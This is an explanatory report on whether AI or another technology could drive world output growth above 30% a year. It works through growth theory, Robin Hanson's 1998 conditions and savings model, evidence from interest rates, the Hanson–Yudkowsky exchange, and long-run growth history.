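# Could a new technology cause explosive economic growth? What a persuasive argument must show

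## What do economists mean by explosive growth?

Explosive growth is a hypothetical rise in world output of more than 30% a year, about ten times today's rate. At that pace the world economy would double in under three years. Most recent writing on the subject is about artificial intelligence (AI), because machines that could do nearly all human work would stop the supply of workers from limiting production, which investment cannot do today.

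In *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) asked what someone who expects a new technology to cause explosive economic growth must show. He answered that a persuasive argument should explain, in standard economic terms, why the technology would meet certain conditions that no technology up to then appeared to have met.

### Output and how fast it grows

Output is everything an economy produces in a year, with each good or service weighted by its value. Economists call a country's output gross domestic product (GDP) and the world's output gross world product. Tom Davidson's *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, uses an equivalent definition, the number of people multiplied by their average income. The definitions are equivalent because the money a customer spends on a haircut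 is income for the barber. Statisticians remove inflation before they compute growth, so 3% growth means 3% more goods and services, or better ones.

The growth rate is the percentage by which output rises in a year. Each year's growth builds on the last, so a steady rate doubles output at regular intervals. The doubling time is ln 2 divided by ln(1 + g), where g is the growth rate as a fraction and ln is the natural logarithm. It is 35 years at 2%, 23 years at 3% and 2.6 years at 30%.

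World output has grown by about 3% a year since 1900, on Davidson's figures. The International Monetary Fund puts growth at 3.5% for 2025 and forecasts 3.1% for 2026 and 3.4% for 2027, according to KBC's *IMF raises 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1%*. Output per person, which excludes growth due to a larger population, has risen by roughly 2% a year in the United States for 150 years, as Charles Jones (2026) notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. Americans adopted electric light, the internal combustion engine, antibiotics, semiconductors and the internet in that time. Jones observes, in a passage quoted in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), that apparently none of these changed the long-run rate.

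The 30% threshold applies to total world output. Davidson uses it, and so does the research group Epoch AI in its review of the arguments, *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023). The review's definition is stricter, requiring world output in some year to exceed 130% of its highest level in any earlier year. A rebound from a disaster may therefore not count. If output fell from 100 to 60 and then recovered to 90, it would have grown by 50% but would still be well below the required 130.

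Nothing in growth theory makes 30% a special number. Davidson notes in his full report, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), that his colleague Ajeya Cotra used a range of 20–30% to define "transformative AI", and an economy growing at 20% would still double in under four years. But the threshold is high enough that a good decade doesn't qualify. In ten years, an economy grows by about a third at 3% a year and becomes almost fourteen times as large at 30%. Davidson gives the example of electrification, which took Britain and the United States from 1880 to 1950 and would take seven years if everything ran ten times as fast. Some fields, such as fundamental physics, could continue at their present pace if other sectors grew fast enough to reach the overall rate.

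### What goes into output

A production function is an equation that gives the quantity of output for any quantities of inputs, in the way that a baker can work out how many loaves to expect from so many ovens and so many hours of work. One common version, which Erdil and Besiroglu use in one of their models, is

Y = A × K^0.3 × L^0.7

Y is output. K is capital, meaning machines, buildings and equipment, such as a bakery's ovens. (Hanson uses the word more broadly, for anything that helps to make products people want, including a musician's skill.) L is labour, such as the bakers' hours. A is total factor productivity, or TFP, which accounts for the output growth that more capital and labour do not explain. A recipe that gets more bread from the same ovens and bakers raises TFP.

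An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another. The exponents in the equation are elasticities. If the bakery gets 10% more ovens and nothing else changes, it makes about 3% more bread. If bakers' hours rise by 10% instead, it makes about 7% more.

The same exponents also show how income is divided between capital and labour. *Economic growth under transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2020) explains that where firms compete for inputs, each unit of an input earns what one more unit would add to output. The capital share is the fraction of income that goes to the owners of capital, here 30 cents of every dollar the bakery earns, and the labour share is the rest. In the developed world, the capital share has stayed near one third.

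Returns to scale describe how output changes when all the inputs grow together. If adding a second, identical bakery doubles the bread, returns are constant. In Trammell and Korinek's larger example, doubling the earth, with all its labour and capital, would presumably double output. Increasing one input alone does much less. In the equation above, doubling the ovens without hiring anyone raises output by only 23%, and the next 23% takes twice as many new ovens as the first. Economists call this diminishing returns, which Davidson illustrates with laptops. The first billion go to the people who can make best use of them, but by the time there are ten billion, another billion hardly matters because there are no more people to use them.

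Unlike an oven, a recipe can be used in every bakery at once, and the same is true of technology in general. Doubling capital and labour doubles output, and doubling TFP as well quadruples it, so production has increasing returns when technology is counted as an input. How much this matters for growth depends on which inputs are accumulable, meaning that people can increase their supply by investing output. Ovens are accumulable because a baker can buy more of them with last year's profits, but labour is not, because investing profits doesn't increase the number of people. An input whose supply nobody can increase at all, such as land, is a fixed factor.

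The elasticity of substitution, written σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. If one input's price falls by 1% relative to the other's, buyers use σ% more of it relative to the other. Left and right shoes have a σ of zero, since nobody buys extra left shoes because they are cheap. Two brands of the same flour have a very high σ. Economists call inputs complements when σ is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1.

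The dividing line is at 1 because an input's share of total income shrinks as the input becomes plentiful if σ is below 1, and grows if σ is above 1. When a complement becomes plentiful, its price falls by a larger percentage than its quantity rises, so its owners receive a smaller share. Trammell and Korinek give the example of food, which took up a larger part of people's incomes when it was scarce. Handmade and factory-made goods are substitutes, and factory-made goods took a growing share as factories multiplied. In the bakery equation σ is exactly 1, so the shares stay at 30 and 70 percent however many ovens the owner buys. Trammell and Korinek's *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023) puts the σ between capital and labour in today's economy at 1 or below. Much of the argument about AI is over whether it would push σ above 1.

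### One-time gains and lasting ones

Suppose a new technology makes the whole economy 50% more productive and businesses take ten years to adopt it. Annual growth is about 4 percentage points higher during that decade, because 1.04 multiplied by itself ten times is roughly 1.5. An economy that was growing by 2% a year now grows by about 6%. In the eleventh year, it grows by 2% again. This is called a level effect because output stays 50% higher than it would have been, but growth rises only temporarily.

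A growth effect is a lasting change in the growth rate. A permanent rise from 2% to 3% a year at first adds less to output than a one-time 50% gain with growth still at 2%, but it adds more after about 42 years, and the gap keeps widening.

People can easily mistake a level effect for a lasting rise in the growth rate while it is happening, because ten years of 6% growth look the same in the statistics whatever comes afterwards. The size of a level effect depends partly on how much of the economy the technology touches. Conversable Economist, discussing Jones, considers the case where AI makes all software free. Software is about 2% of the US economy, so the boost to output would be finite.

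A level effect could still meet the 30% definition if it were large and fast enough. If world output would otherwise grow 3% a year, a technology would have to add about 26% to it to produce one explosive year. For ten explosive years in a row, output in the tenth year would have to be about ten times what it would otherwise have been. Erdil and Besiroglu include such a surge, caused by rapid automation, among their three routes to explosive growth, and they allow that it may be temporary. A claim that AI will cause explosive growth is therefore incomplete unless it specifies how long the growth would last.

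### Exponential, faster than exponential, hyperbolic

Growth at a constant percentage rate is exponential, whether the rate is 2% or 30%. Trammell and Korinek illustrate the difference between exponential and faster-than-exponential growth with robots that build robots. If each robot can build half a robot a year, and their owners set 60% of them to this work, the number of robots grows at a constant 30% a year, ignoring breakdowns. If the robots also get better at building, the growth rate rises, so growth is faster than exponential.

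Even then the acceleration may be mild. If the growth rate rose by a tenth of a percentage point every year, it would take 280 years to get from 2% to 30%, and it would never become infinite. Hyperbolic growth is the extreme case. The rate rises so quickly that, in the equation, output becomes infinite at a finite date, called a singularity. Trammell and Korinek call the milder kind a "Type I growth explosion" and the hyperbolic kind a "Type II".

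The standard equation for hyperbolic growth makes the growth rate depend on the size of the economy:

g = g₀ × Y^ε

Here g₀ is today's growth rate, Y is output measured so that today's output is 1, and ε is the elasticity of the growth rate with respect to output, so a 1% rise in output raises the growth rate by ε%. For example, if ε is 0.5 and the economy is growing at 2%, a 1% rise in output raises the growth rate to 2.01%, not 2.5%. Growth is exponential if ε is zero and reaches a singularity in finite time if ε is even slightly above zero.

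The date is easiest to find by following 1/g, the reciprocal of the growth rate. Output grows at rate g, so the growth rate itself grows at rate ε × g, and it follows that 1/g falls by exactly ε every year. A growth rate of 2% has a reciprocal of 50. Growth becomes infinite when the reciprocal reaches zero, and it passes 30% when the reciprocal reaches 3.33. That gives two formulas:

Years until infinity = 1 / (ε × g₀)

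Years until 30% growth = (1/ε) × (1/g₀ − 1/0.30)

With a starting rate of 2% and ε at 0.5, infinity comes after 100 years and 30% growth after about 93. The value of 0.5 is close to an actual estimate: David Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, fitted a version of this equation with random shocks to estimates of world output since 10,000 BCE and got 0.55. The path looks like this beside an economy that simply keeps growing at 2%:

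| Years from now | Growth rate | Output (today = 1) | Output at a steady 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 1 | 1 |
| 25 | 2.7% | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 50 | 4% | 4 | 2.7 |
| 75 | 8% | 16 | 4.5 |
| 90 | 20% | 100 | 6.0 |
| 93 | 30% | 225 | 6.5 |

For the first 25 years, the two economies would be hard to tell apart. After fifty years, the accelerating one grows at 4%, which is fast for a rich country but far from explosive. Nearly all the acceleration comes in the last ten years before the singularity. So a model can "explode" in the mathematical sense and still predict only modest growth for decades, while the robots that copy themselves at a constant rate grow at 30% from the first year without ever reaching a singularity. Hyperbolic growth and explosive growth are therefore different things, and papers that use the word "explosion" for both can confuse readers.

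The dates also depend heavily on the starting growth rate. If growth starts at the world's 3% instead of 2%, the wait for 30% growth falls from 93 years to 60. If some earlier gain had already lifted growth to 10%, the wait would be 13 years. A lower ε lengthens the wait. With ε at 0.1 and growth starting at 2%, it is 467 years. Reporting that a model contains a singularity therefore tells readers very little without the starting growth rate and ε.

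No economy can produce an infinite amount of anything. Trammell and Korinek treat the singularity as a benchmark that real growth might resemble for some time, until it ran into limits such as land or energy. Growth can also stop resembling a singularity for other reasons. In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted the hyperbolic equation to two thousand years of world population and, as Roodman recounts, calculated that the population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. The equation assumed that a larger population would always grow faster, but population growth had slowed to about 1% a year by the time Roodman wrote, after people in one country after another chose to have fewer children as they grew richer.

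## What did Robin Hanson say such a technology must do?

Hanson's 1998 paper begins with the decision to invest, whereas von Foerster's equation left out parents' decisions about having children. An economy grows when people use resources to make more capital instead of consuming them, and they do so only if they expect a good enough return. Hanson therefore asked how a technology would have to change those returns, and how savers would respond.

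### Projects, savers and the marginal project

Investors could rank all the investments that present technology makes possible from the highest return to the lowest. A second bakery in a town with long queues might earn 20% a year, and repainting a warehouse might earn 1%. Hanson calls this list the demand for investment capital, because the projects need capital to go ahead. The supply comes from people willing to save, who save more when they expect higher returns. Investors work down the list until the next project would pay less than savers require. The last project they undertake is the marginal project, and its return is the market rate of return.

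A new technology changes the list, but Hanson assumed that it doesn't change the savers much, because their patience comes from human nature. He used evolution to estimate how patient they are. A child carries half of a parent's genes, so natural selection should favour parents who value resources for a child a generation from now half as much as resources for themselves today. If the value halves every 23 years, it falls by 3% a year.

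The supply curve shows the return savers require to save a given amount. Hanson's curve is nearly flat over most of its length, then rises sharply as saving approaches a limit. On the flat part, a slightly higher return brings in much more saving. A technology that adds good projects to the list therefore leads people to save more, while the market return hardly changes. Hanson calls this the slow growth mode.

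On the steep part, which is the fast mode, people already save almost as much as they ever will, because fast growth is about to make them much richer and they want to enjoy some of that wealth now. Better projects can't get them to save much more, so the return rises instead, and growth can rise with it. Hanson placed the world economy of the 1990s on the flat part, some way short of the bend.

### Races to be first

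Hanson argued that if a technology made the projects at the top of the list enormously profitable, investors would use up the extra profit in a race. Without that race, it seems that the average return and growth could soar even if the marginal project stayed poor.

Suppose that a satellite network costs $1 billion and that only the first one will find customers. A firm that built it today would earn $20 million a year, a return of 2%. Each year of waiting adds $10 million to the yearly earnings, because technology improves and the market grows, so a firm that could wait twenty years would earn 22%. But a firm that plans to build in year ten, for a return of 12%, will lose to a rival that builds in year nine for 11%, and that rival will lose to one that builds in year eight. If the market return is 5%, some firm will build the network in year three, when it earns 5%, and no firm will get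 the 22% return.

Hanson's own examples are Microsoft and Batman. In 1998 Microsoft's dominance in operating systems let it make many attractive investments that no one else could. But anyone could once have competed for that dominance, and the competitors had tried harder because they could foresee the later profits. One group owned the right to make the next Batman film, but anyone could have tried to create a popular comic strip. In each case, investors who entered at the start could expect only an ordinary return.

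So in the slow mode, the width of the demand curve matters much more than its height. If a technology triples returns in two industries out of twenty, firms enter those two sooner, returns there fall back to the market rate, and the marginal project elsewhere earns the same return as before. Hanson concluded that such a technology may have no effect on growth if investors anticipate it. To raise the market return, a technology must improve the worst project that anyone in the world undertakes. He took this to mean that it must make almost all forms of capital much more productive.

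Breadth is hard to achieve because most production needs many inputs at once. Hanson's examples include land, energy, specialised workers, waste disposal, advertising, courts and regulatory approval. Even if electricity cost nothing to generate, consumers would still pay for its transport, which he says makes up most of the price. Computers were getting cheaper very fast, but training people to understand both computers and a particular trade was not. An input that improves more slowly than the others eventually limits the whole process. Hanson described such bottlenecks only in words, but later economists have modelled them.

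### The equations

In his appendix, Hanson turns the argument about savers and projects into a small model. He calls the total return A, but this report uses R because A already stands for technology in the bakery equation.

| Letter | Meaning | Value for 1995 |
|---|---|---|
| p | Discount rate: how much less people value the same consumption for each year they wait | 3% |
| a | Risk aversion: the percentage by which an extra dollar loses value to someone whose consumption rises by 1% | 1 |
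| g | Growth of consumption per person | 2% |
| n | Growth of population | 1.4% |
| r | Market rate of return, after inflation | 5% |
| R | Total return on the marginal project, including what goes to people other than its investors | 10% |
| i | Captured share: the fraction of R that investors receive | 50% |
| s | Savings: the fraction of the world's capital that is making more capital | 34% |

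The value of s is higher than the savings rates in national statistics because Hanson counts skills as capital, so a student in a classroom is an investment. He chose the 50% for the captured share, by his own account, somewhat arbitrarily. Three equations connect the letters:

r = p + a·g

r = i·R

g + n = s·R

The first equation describes savers. People who will consume 2% more next year value an extra dollar next year 2% less than they otherwise would, and they value it another 3% less because they must wait, so they will lend only if they earn 5% a year. The second describes how investors and everyone else divide the proceeds. If a firm's new process yields 10% a year but competitors copy it and get half of the benefit, the firm earns 5%. The third accounts for the growth of capital. If 34% of all capital is making more capital, at a rate of 10% a year, then total capital grows by 3.4%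 a year, which is enough for the population to grow by 1.4% and consumption per person by 2%.

A fourth relation, R = R(s), represents the list of projects. It gives the return on the marginal project, the worst one funded, when savings are s. Hanson left the shape of R(s) open because it depends on technology. The accounting equation instead needs the average return on all funded projects. Hanson can use R for both returns only because he assumes that races make them equal.

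To find the supply curve, start with the first two equations. Both give r, so

i·R = p + a·g

The third equation can be written as g = s·R − n. Putting this in place of g gives

i·R = p + a·s·R − a·n

and collecting the terms with R gives

R = (p − a·n) / (i − a·s)

This is the return that savers require, directly and through the captured share, when savings are s. Growth follows from g = s·R − n:

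g = (s·p − i·n) / (i − a·s)

In both the web text and the journal's PDF of Hanson's paper, the numerator of the second formula is s·(p − n). With the 1995 values, that formula gives 3.4%, which is the growth of total output, while the version above gives the correct 2%. Both texts also give the condition for the curve's shape as p less than a·n, but p should be greater than a·n, as it is in Hanson's own numbers (3% against 1.4%). Neither error changes his conclusions.

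### What 30% growth would take

Suppose that consumption per person grows by 30% a year and that p, a, n and i keep their 1995 values. Savers then require 3% + 30% = 33%. Investors capture half of the total return, so the marginal project must yield 66%. Total output grows by 31.4%, and dividing this by 66% gives savings of about 48%. The same steps give the other rows of this table:

| Growth per person (g) | Market return (r) | Total return on the marginal project (R) | Savings (s) | Savings relative to captured share (s/i) |
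|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5% | 10% | 34% | 68% |
| 5% | 8% | 16% | 40% | 80% |
| 10% | 13% | 26% | 44% | 88% |
| 30% | 33% | 66% | 48% | 95% |
| 100% | 103% | 206% | 49% | 98% |

The last column shows where the economy is on the supply curve. Explosive growth moves the economy from 68% to 95%, and savings rise by less than half. The return on the worst project in the world has to rise almost sevenfold.

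The required returns depend on *a*. If *a* is 2, so that people lose interest in extra consumption faster as they get richer, 30% growth requires a market return of 63% and a total return of 126%. If *a* is 0.5, it requires 18% and 36%. The discount rate matters far less, since cutting it from 3% to 1% lowers the required market return only from 33% to 31%.

Hanson derived three formal conditions for growth far above the discount rate:

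- i < a. With a at 1, investors must capture less than the whole return, so that investment on balance helps other people instead of harming them.
- s ≈ i/a. Savings must be close to the captured share.
- R(i/a) must be far greater than p. The marginal project must still pay very well when savings are that high.

A captured share (i) above 1 would mean that investors gain partly at others' expense, as they might from overfishing a shared fishery. If i were 1.2, even an economy that put all its capital into making more capital could grow by only 6.6% per person, with a market return of 9.6%. No technology could raise growth further unless it also changed the share that investors capture.

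Hanson writes that savings must be "carefully balanced" near the captured share. This wouldn't take an unlikely coincidence, because savers would bring it about themselves. If the marginal project still has a very high return at s = i/a, supply and demand meet just below that point. Someone arguing for explosive growth therefore has to defend the captured share and the return on the marginal project, and the level of savings follows from those two.

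Hanson also used the model to project s/i. From growth rates for four dates, he calculated that s/i was 13% in 1750, 34% in 1825, 50% in 1905 and 68% in 1995, while the market return rose only from 3% to 5%. If s/i kept rising by about 20 percentage points a century, it would approach 100% near 2150. So the combined effect of all new technologies might bring about the fast mode in a century and a half, even if no single technology could.

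The projection is weak. Hanson didn't measure savings. He calculated s/i from growth rates and his assumed values of p and a, so the trend in s/i just restates the trend in growth. The figure for 1750 is based on two countries. The trend has since reversed. With population growing by about 1% a year and the International Monetary Fund's forecast of 3.1% output growth for 2026, the same calculation gives 61%, less than in 1995. Hanson called the outcome possible but not obvious.

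He was more doubtful about single technologies, and he demanded an explanation in standard economic terms from anyone who expects one to meet these conditions.

### Where the argument could fail

The claim about races holds only if investors see the opportunity coming and can enter. If a technology surprises them, the first firms to use it earn more than the market return until others catch up. A firm with a long patent, or a secret others can't discover, may earn more for decades. Hanson's appendix treats lasting property rights as equivalent to a lower captured share, which leaves the equations unchanged but makes i vary with savings. The races are therefore a good reason to doubt that a foreseeable improvement in a few industries would speed up growth, but a weaker basis for judging the effect of an abrupt change.

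The step from the marginal project to "almost all forms of capital" is also weaker than it looks. The formal condition is that returns stay high when the world saves about as much as it ever will, and a single field could meet it by absorbing enough capital. Suppose that factories for robots and the machines that make them could absorb nearly half of the world's capital at a total return of 66%. Investors would fund these factories instead of repainting warehouses, so the marginal project would be another robot factory. The technology would then meet the condition without improving warehouses. Hanson could answer that returns would fall long before then because the factories would run short of sites, permits, power or trained staff. That may well be true, but it follows from bottlenecks, not from the ranking of projects.

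The equations can't settle the matter because they lump all capital together, treating a lathe, a surgeon's training and a patent as units of the same thing. Hanson calls this the model's main simplification. Because of it, the model cannot represent one input limiting another, or machines taking over work that only people could do before.

The supply curve has its flat and steep parts only if p is greater than a·n, which with Hanson's values means population growth below 3% a year. He notes that the curve keeps its shape as long as population growth stays below twice its 1998 rate. Human populations meet that condition comfortably, but workers that a factory can build might not. If such workers count as population and their number grows by 5% a year, the total return falls as savings rise, from 20% at savings of 60% to 4% at savings of 100%. The curve then lacks the flat part that kept growth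 slow. If the workers count as capital instead, n stays low and the curve keeps its shape, but the result depends on how many workers investors can add before the return falls, and a model with one kind of capital cannot be used to work that out.

### Do interest rates rise when people expect growth?

The argument depends more on the equation r = p + a·g than on its other parts, as an early exchange shows. On 18 March 1998 Hanson posted a first version to the Extropians email list, a forum for enthusiasts of radical future technology. In that post, *Why growth may stay slow*, Hanson (1998) reasoned that returns on investment would stay near their historical level, so growth would stay slow too. A reader, Dan Clemmensen, objected that better tools could make technologists more productive even if investment stayed flat. In *Re: Why growth may stay slow*, Hanson (1998) conceded that if productivity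 could rise quickly while returns stayed low, his argument did not imply slow productivity growth. Clemmensen (1998), in a post with the same title, then suggested that slow economic growth and explosive technical growth might happen together.

The published model closes this gap, at least for economic growth. If consumption per person were rising by 30% a year for any reason, people would want to spend some of their future wealth now, and nobody would lend at less than 33%. So low returns and explosive growth could not coexist for long. But this holds only if people foresee the growth and weigh the future as the equation describes.

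If they do, market prices should reflect what investors expect. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue that real interest rates should rise if people expect AI to cause very fast growth. They argue that rates should also rise if people fear extinction, because people who may not live to spend their savings have less reason to save. By this reasoning, low long-term rates are evidence that investors expect neither.

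The evidence so far doesn't show the predicted rise. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi) found that long-term US bond yields typically fell around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024 and stayed lower for weeks. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r∗?*, studied the natural rate of interest, the short-term real rate that would prevail without temporary disturbances. Many estimates of the US natural rate have risen by about 1 percentage point since 2020, and several economists credit AI with part of the rise. But in the four daily estimates Christensen and Rudebusch took from bond prices, the rate fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points in the three-day periods around major AI releases. News about government deficits explained about a fifth of the overall rise, and news from the central bank explained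 none of it. They call the rise a puzzle and allow that a short sample or badly chosen dates could be why they didn't explain more of it.

Investors may not expect explosive growth. But bond yields also don't measure Hanson's r, which he defined as the market rate of return and "not the risk-less interest rate". The two rates can move in opposite directions. *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) presents a model in which AI that can do most human work raises growth from 2% to 11%, while the return on safe assets falls to near zero. The extra return on shares over safe assets rises from 6% to over 20%, so shareholders earn more than the 14% that Hanson's equation gives for 11% growth. Falling bond yields are therefore weak evidence that the equation is wrong or that investors have dismissed explosive growth. Returns on business capital would be a better test.

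Hanson's assumption that the supply of savings stays fixed has held up less well. Rachel (2025), in *What Next for r∗?*, attributes a fall of about 5 percentage points in the natural rate in advanced economies to large changes in the demand for capital and especially in its supply. A shift of that size matters a lot in the slow mode, where Hanson puts the whole market return at about 5%. It matters little to the conditions for explosive growth, because such growth would raise the required return by 28 points. A change in the supply of savings could offset that rise only if savers stopped caring how much richer they were about to become. Hanson's evolutionary argument gives a reason to doubt that people would stop caring, but it applies only to human investors.

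### The exchange with Yudkowsky

In September 1998, three months after the paper appeared, Hanson put his challenge to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thought he could meet it. Yudkowsky, later a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, was then working on designs for an AI that could improve itself. In *Re: Singularity: Human AI to superhuman*, Hanson (1998) asked him for his best argument for sudden, very rapid growth of the world economy. He also asked which precedents Yudkowsky would accept as relevant, suggesting the growth of cities, progress in science and advances in computer hardware, among others.

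Yudkowsky (1998), in *Re: Human AI to superhuman*, accepted none of them. He wrote that he neither knew nor cared about economic growth as such. For technical reasons, he expected specific events, above all the creation of minds with a billion times a human's raw power. He thought that once machines or enhanced humans were somewhat more intelligent than people, they could solve the research problems blocking much faster computers, which would make still greater intelligence possible.

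Hanson (1998), in *Singularity: Human AI to superhuman*, replied that "X times human power" has no clear meaning, since machines already did arithmetic that much faster than people. He proposed measuring intelligence by the income a thinker can earn by solving real problems, and the speed of change by economic growth. Hanson said Yudkowsky could use other measures, but had to choose some and say how fast "rapidly" was.

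The closest thing to a coherent argument that Hanson had seen was an older passage by Yudkowsky. Hanson discussed it in a post included in Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), a selection from the debate. In the passage, computer speeds double every two years while humans do the research. Then computers as capable as humans take over. Their first doubling takes two years, but they then think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. These times add up to four years, at which point computing power becomes infinite.

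Hanson objected that history shows no such relation between research effort and speed of progress. The number of people had tripled since 1930 without a matching change in how quickly hardware improved. He also did not think that doubling the number of hardware researchers next year would halve the doubling time. But he had no data on the number of researchers, and asked whether anyone else did.

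Yudkowsky (1998), in *Re: Singularity: The Moore's Law Argument*, answered that he had meant the passage as an illustration, not a plausible course of events. His real argument was that once technology can raise intelligence, positive feedback makes the rate of progress depend on how much progress there has already been. With a computer as powerful as a brain and a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, he thought he could produce a smarter-than-human intelligence within five years, and that the singularity would follow between one hour and one year later.

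By the standard of Hanson's paper, Yudkowsky had not yet made an argument for explosive growth. Feedback alone does not guarantee rapid acceleration, since an economy with a low ε in the hyperbolic equation can take centuries to reach 30% growth. Yudkowsky gave no number for the strength of the feedback, and he didn't connect intelligence to output. Hanson's objection was incomplete too, because he could not say how much faster progress becomes when research effort grows. That depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find, which economists measured only later. In a later post, *Singularity: The Trendline Argument*, Hanson wrote that he had never said the singularity would not happen, only that its proponents had not made clear what it was or argued for it coherently. The two resumed the dispute in 2008, and a book of that debate later appeared under both their names.

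### Hanson's own candidate

On 30 September 1998, less than two weeks after the exchange, Hanson (1998), in *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence*, announced a model of one candidate, machines that can replace human workers. In the model, these machines could easily make the economy grow ten times as fast or more. Eighteen months later, Hanson (2000), in *Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?*, wrote that he now basically predicted a "singularity" within the next century.

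This was hard to reconcile with the 1998 paper, which had called it unlikely that any single technology could quickly bring about the fast mode. Finney (2004) asked how both could be right in a post titled *Robin Hanson*, which also reprinted an essay by Hanson that contains most of an answer. People spend only a small part of their income on energy or land, so cheaper energy or new land in space would not change much. But about 70% of the world's income pays for human labour, so machines that did this work would have a larger effect. Slow population growth would also no longer limit economic growth.

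Hanson applied the same test in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*. Farming, mining, energy, communications, transport and construction each make up a small percentage of a rich economy. Nanotechnology that builds objects atom by atom would cut the cost of capital for manufacturing, which was less than 10% of US output. Labour's share of income is far larger, and Hanson traces much of capital's share to labour as well. He also predicts that interest rates would be about as high as the growth rate, in line with his 1998 equation.

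So Hanson still held that the technology must apply broadly, and he concluded that machine workers would meet this requirement because nearly every project on the list uses labour. The article doesn't discuss what share of the returns investors would capture. In 1998, his main reason for doubt had been the time that the world economy needs to absorb a new technology. In the article, he assumed from precedent that a new transition would be about as quick, relative to the growth before and after it, as the transitions to farming and industry.

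## How does the history of growth affect the burden of proof?

Hanson's prediction of a new transition relied on precedent, but the historical record supports two opposite expectations. In the richest countries, income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, regardless of what people invented. Over the last 10,000 years, however, world growth has become perhaps a hundred times faster. Someone who expects the steady 2% growth to continue will want very strong evidence before believing that any one technology could cause explosive growth, while someone who expects the long-run acceleration to continue will want less.

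### 150 years of steady growth

Desktop computers now give each user 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s. Charles Jones remarks that we are not 100 million times as productive.

Growth accounting shows how such large improvements can have so little effect on the total. In the simplest version, economists estimate a product's contribution to growth by multiplying its share of spending by the yearly improvement in making it. Farming used to produce about half of GDP and now produces about 2%, according to Benjamin Jones's *Comments on “Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?”*, a review of Davidson's report. A 10% rise in farm productivity would once have raised output by about 5%, but today it would raise it by about 0.2%. Farming kept improving, and in 2018 a farmer in Illinois harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours with a single machine.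 But corn became so cheap that further gains hardly affect total output.

In computing, the number of calculations a dollar buys has risen by more than 30% a year. If 2% of all spending went to a product that improved this fast, it would add about 0.6 percentage points to annual growth, far short of the 27 points needed to go from 3% growth to 30%.

A steady growth rate does not prove that these inventions had no effect, since growth might have slowed without them. Davidson notes that the number of researchers has grown exponentially for about 80 years while income per person kept growing at the same rate, so the same growth now takes far more research. But a technology can evidently be very important without raising growth above its previous rate.

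### 10,000 years of acceleration

In the estimates Davidson uses, world economic growth first passed 0.03% a year in 5000 BCE, 0.3% in 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. Several researchers have fitted equations to estimates like these.

The economist Michael Kremer (1993) studied population rather than output, because for most of history people lived near subsistence and better technology led to more people instead of richer ones. If more people also have more ideas, population should grow faster as it gets larger. Kremer assembled population estimates going back a million years. Using those up to 1960, just before fertility began to fall worldwide, he found that a 1% larger population went with a 1.22% higher growth rate, as Roodman reports. The 1.22 is the ε of the hyperbolic equation, with population in place of output. Kremer was trying to explain past growth and did not predict when an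 explosion would happen. His model also allowed for the recent slowdown in population growth.

Kremer also compared five regions that had no contact with one another after about 10,000 BCE: Eurasia, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island. By 1500, their ranking by technology exactly matched their ranking by initial population. If the two were unrelated, the chance of a perfect match would be 1 in 120. But Davidson notes that other factors could explain part of the ranking. For example, Eurasia seems to have had more domesticable plants and animals than Australia.

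Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, a paper he revised in 2000, looked for jumps instead of a smooth curve. He used 54 estimates of world output since two million BCE, most of them by the economic historian Brad De Long. In the version he prefers, three kinds of growth, each exponential, follow one another:

| Mode | Output doubles every | Becomes the largest part in | Doublings of world output so far |
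|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BCE | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BCE | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | more than 9.2 |

The economy grew about 250 times as fast under farming as under hunting, and about 140 times as fast under industry as under farming. If the next mode of growth were faster by a similar factor, output would double roughly every two weeks. The predicted start of that mode depends on how one measures the length of a mode. One measure gives 1976 or 1996, and another gives 2067 or 2075. In the final version, Hanson (2000) says only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century.

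Even that is a lot to conclude from two transitions. An economy that doubled every two weeks would grow 67-million-fold in a year, and Hanson admits that it is hard to see in detail how this could happen. The model has also predicted recent growth poorly. When the farming and industry parts are equal, the economy should grow at about the average of their two rates. The table therefore implies growth of nearly 6% a year around 2020, but actual growth has been closer to 3%.

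*Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) models economic output over the last 12,000 years with an equation that includes random shocks. The shocks stand for events such as plagues, so the same equation can produce many alternative histories. In one of them the economy takes off before 3000 BCE, and in others it still hasn't by 5000 CE. Actual output mostly stays between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulated histories. Starting from 2019, the model's median date for infinite output is 2047, give or take 16 years.

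That date assumes the world economy is growing faster than it is. With Roodman's ε of 0.55, reaching infinity in 28 years requires initial growth of about 6.5%. Starting from 3%, the same formula gives 61 years, or about 2080. Davidson found the same problem, and when he tied the projection to recent growth, explosive growth came about 40 years later.

### Why the acceleration stopped

Davidson's report offers an explanation that fits both records, based on the fact that everyone can use the same idea at once, unlike an oven. Roodman illustrates the consequence with an economy that has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Suppose that in one generation it invests enough to double all four inputs, which quadruples output. The economy can now invest four times as much, so each input rises by 4 units instead of 1, from 2 to 6. Tripling the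 inputs raises output ninefold, to 36. Growth speeds up because higher output increases every input, including the number of people.

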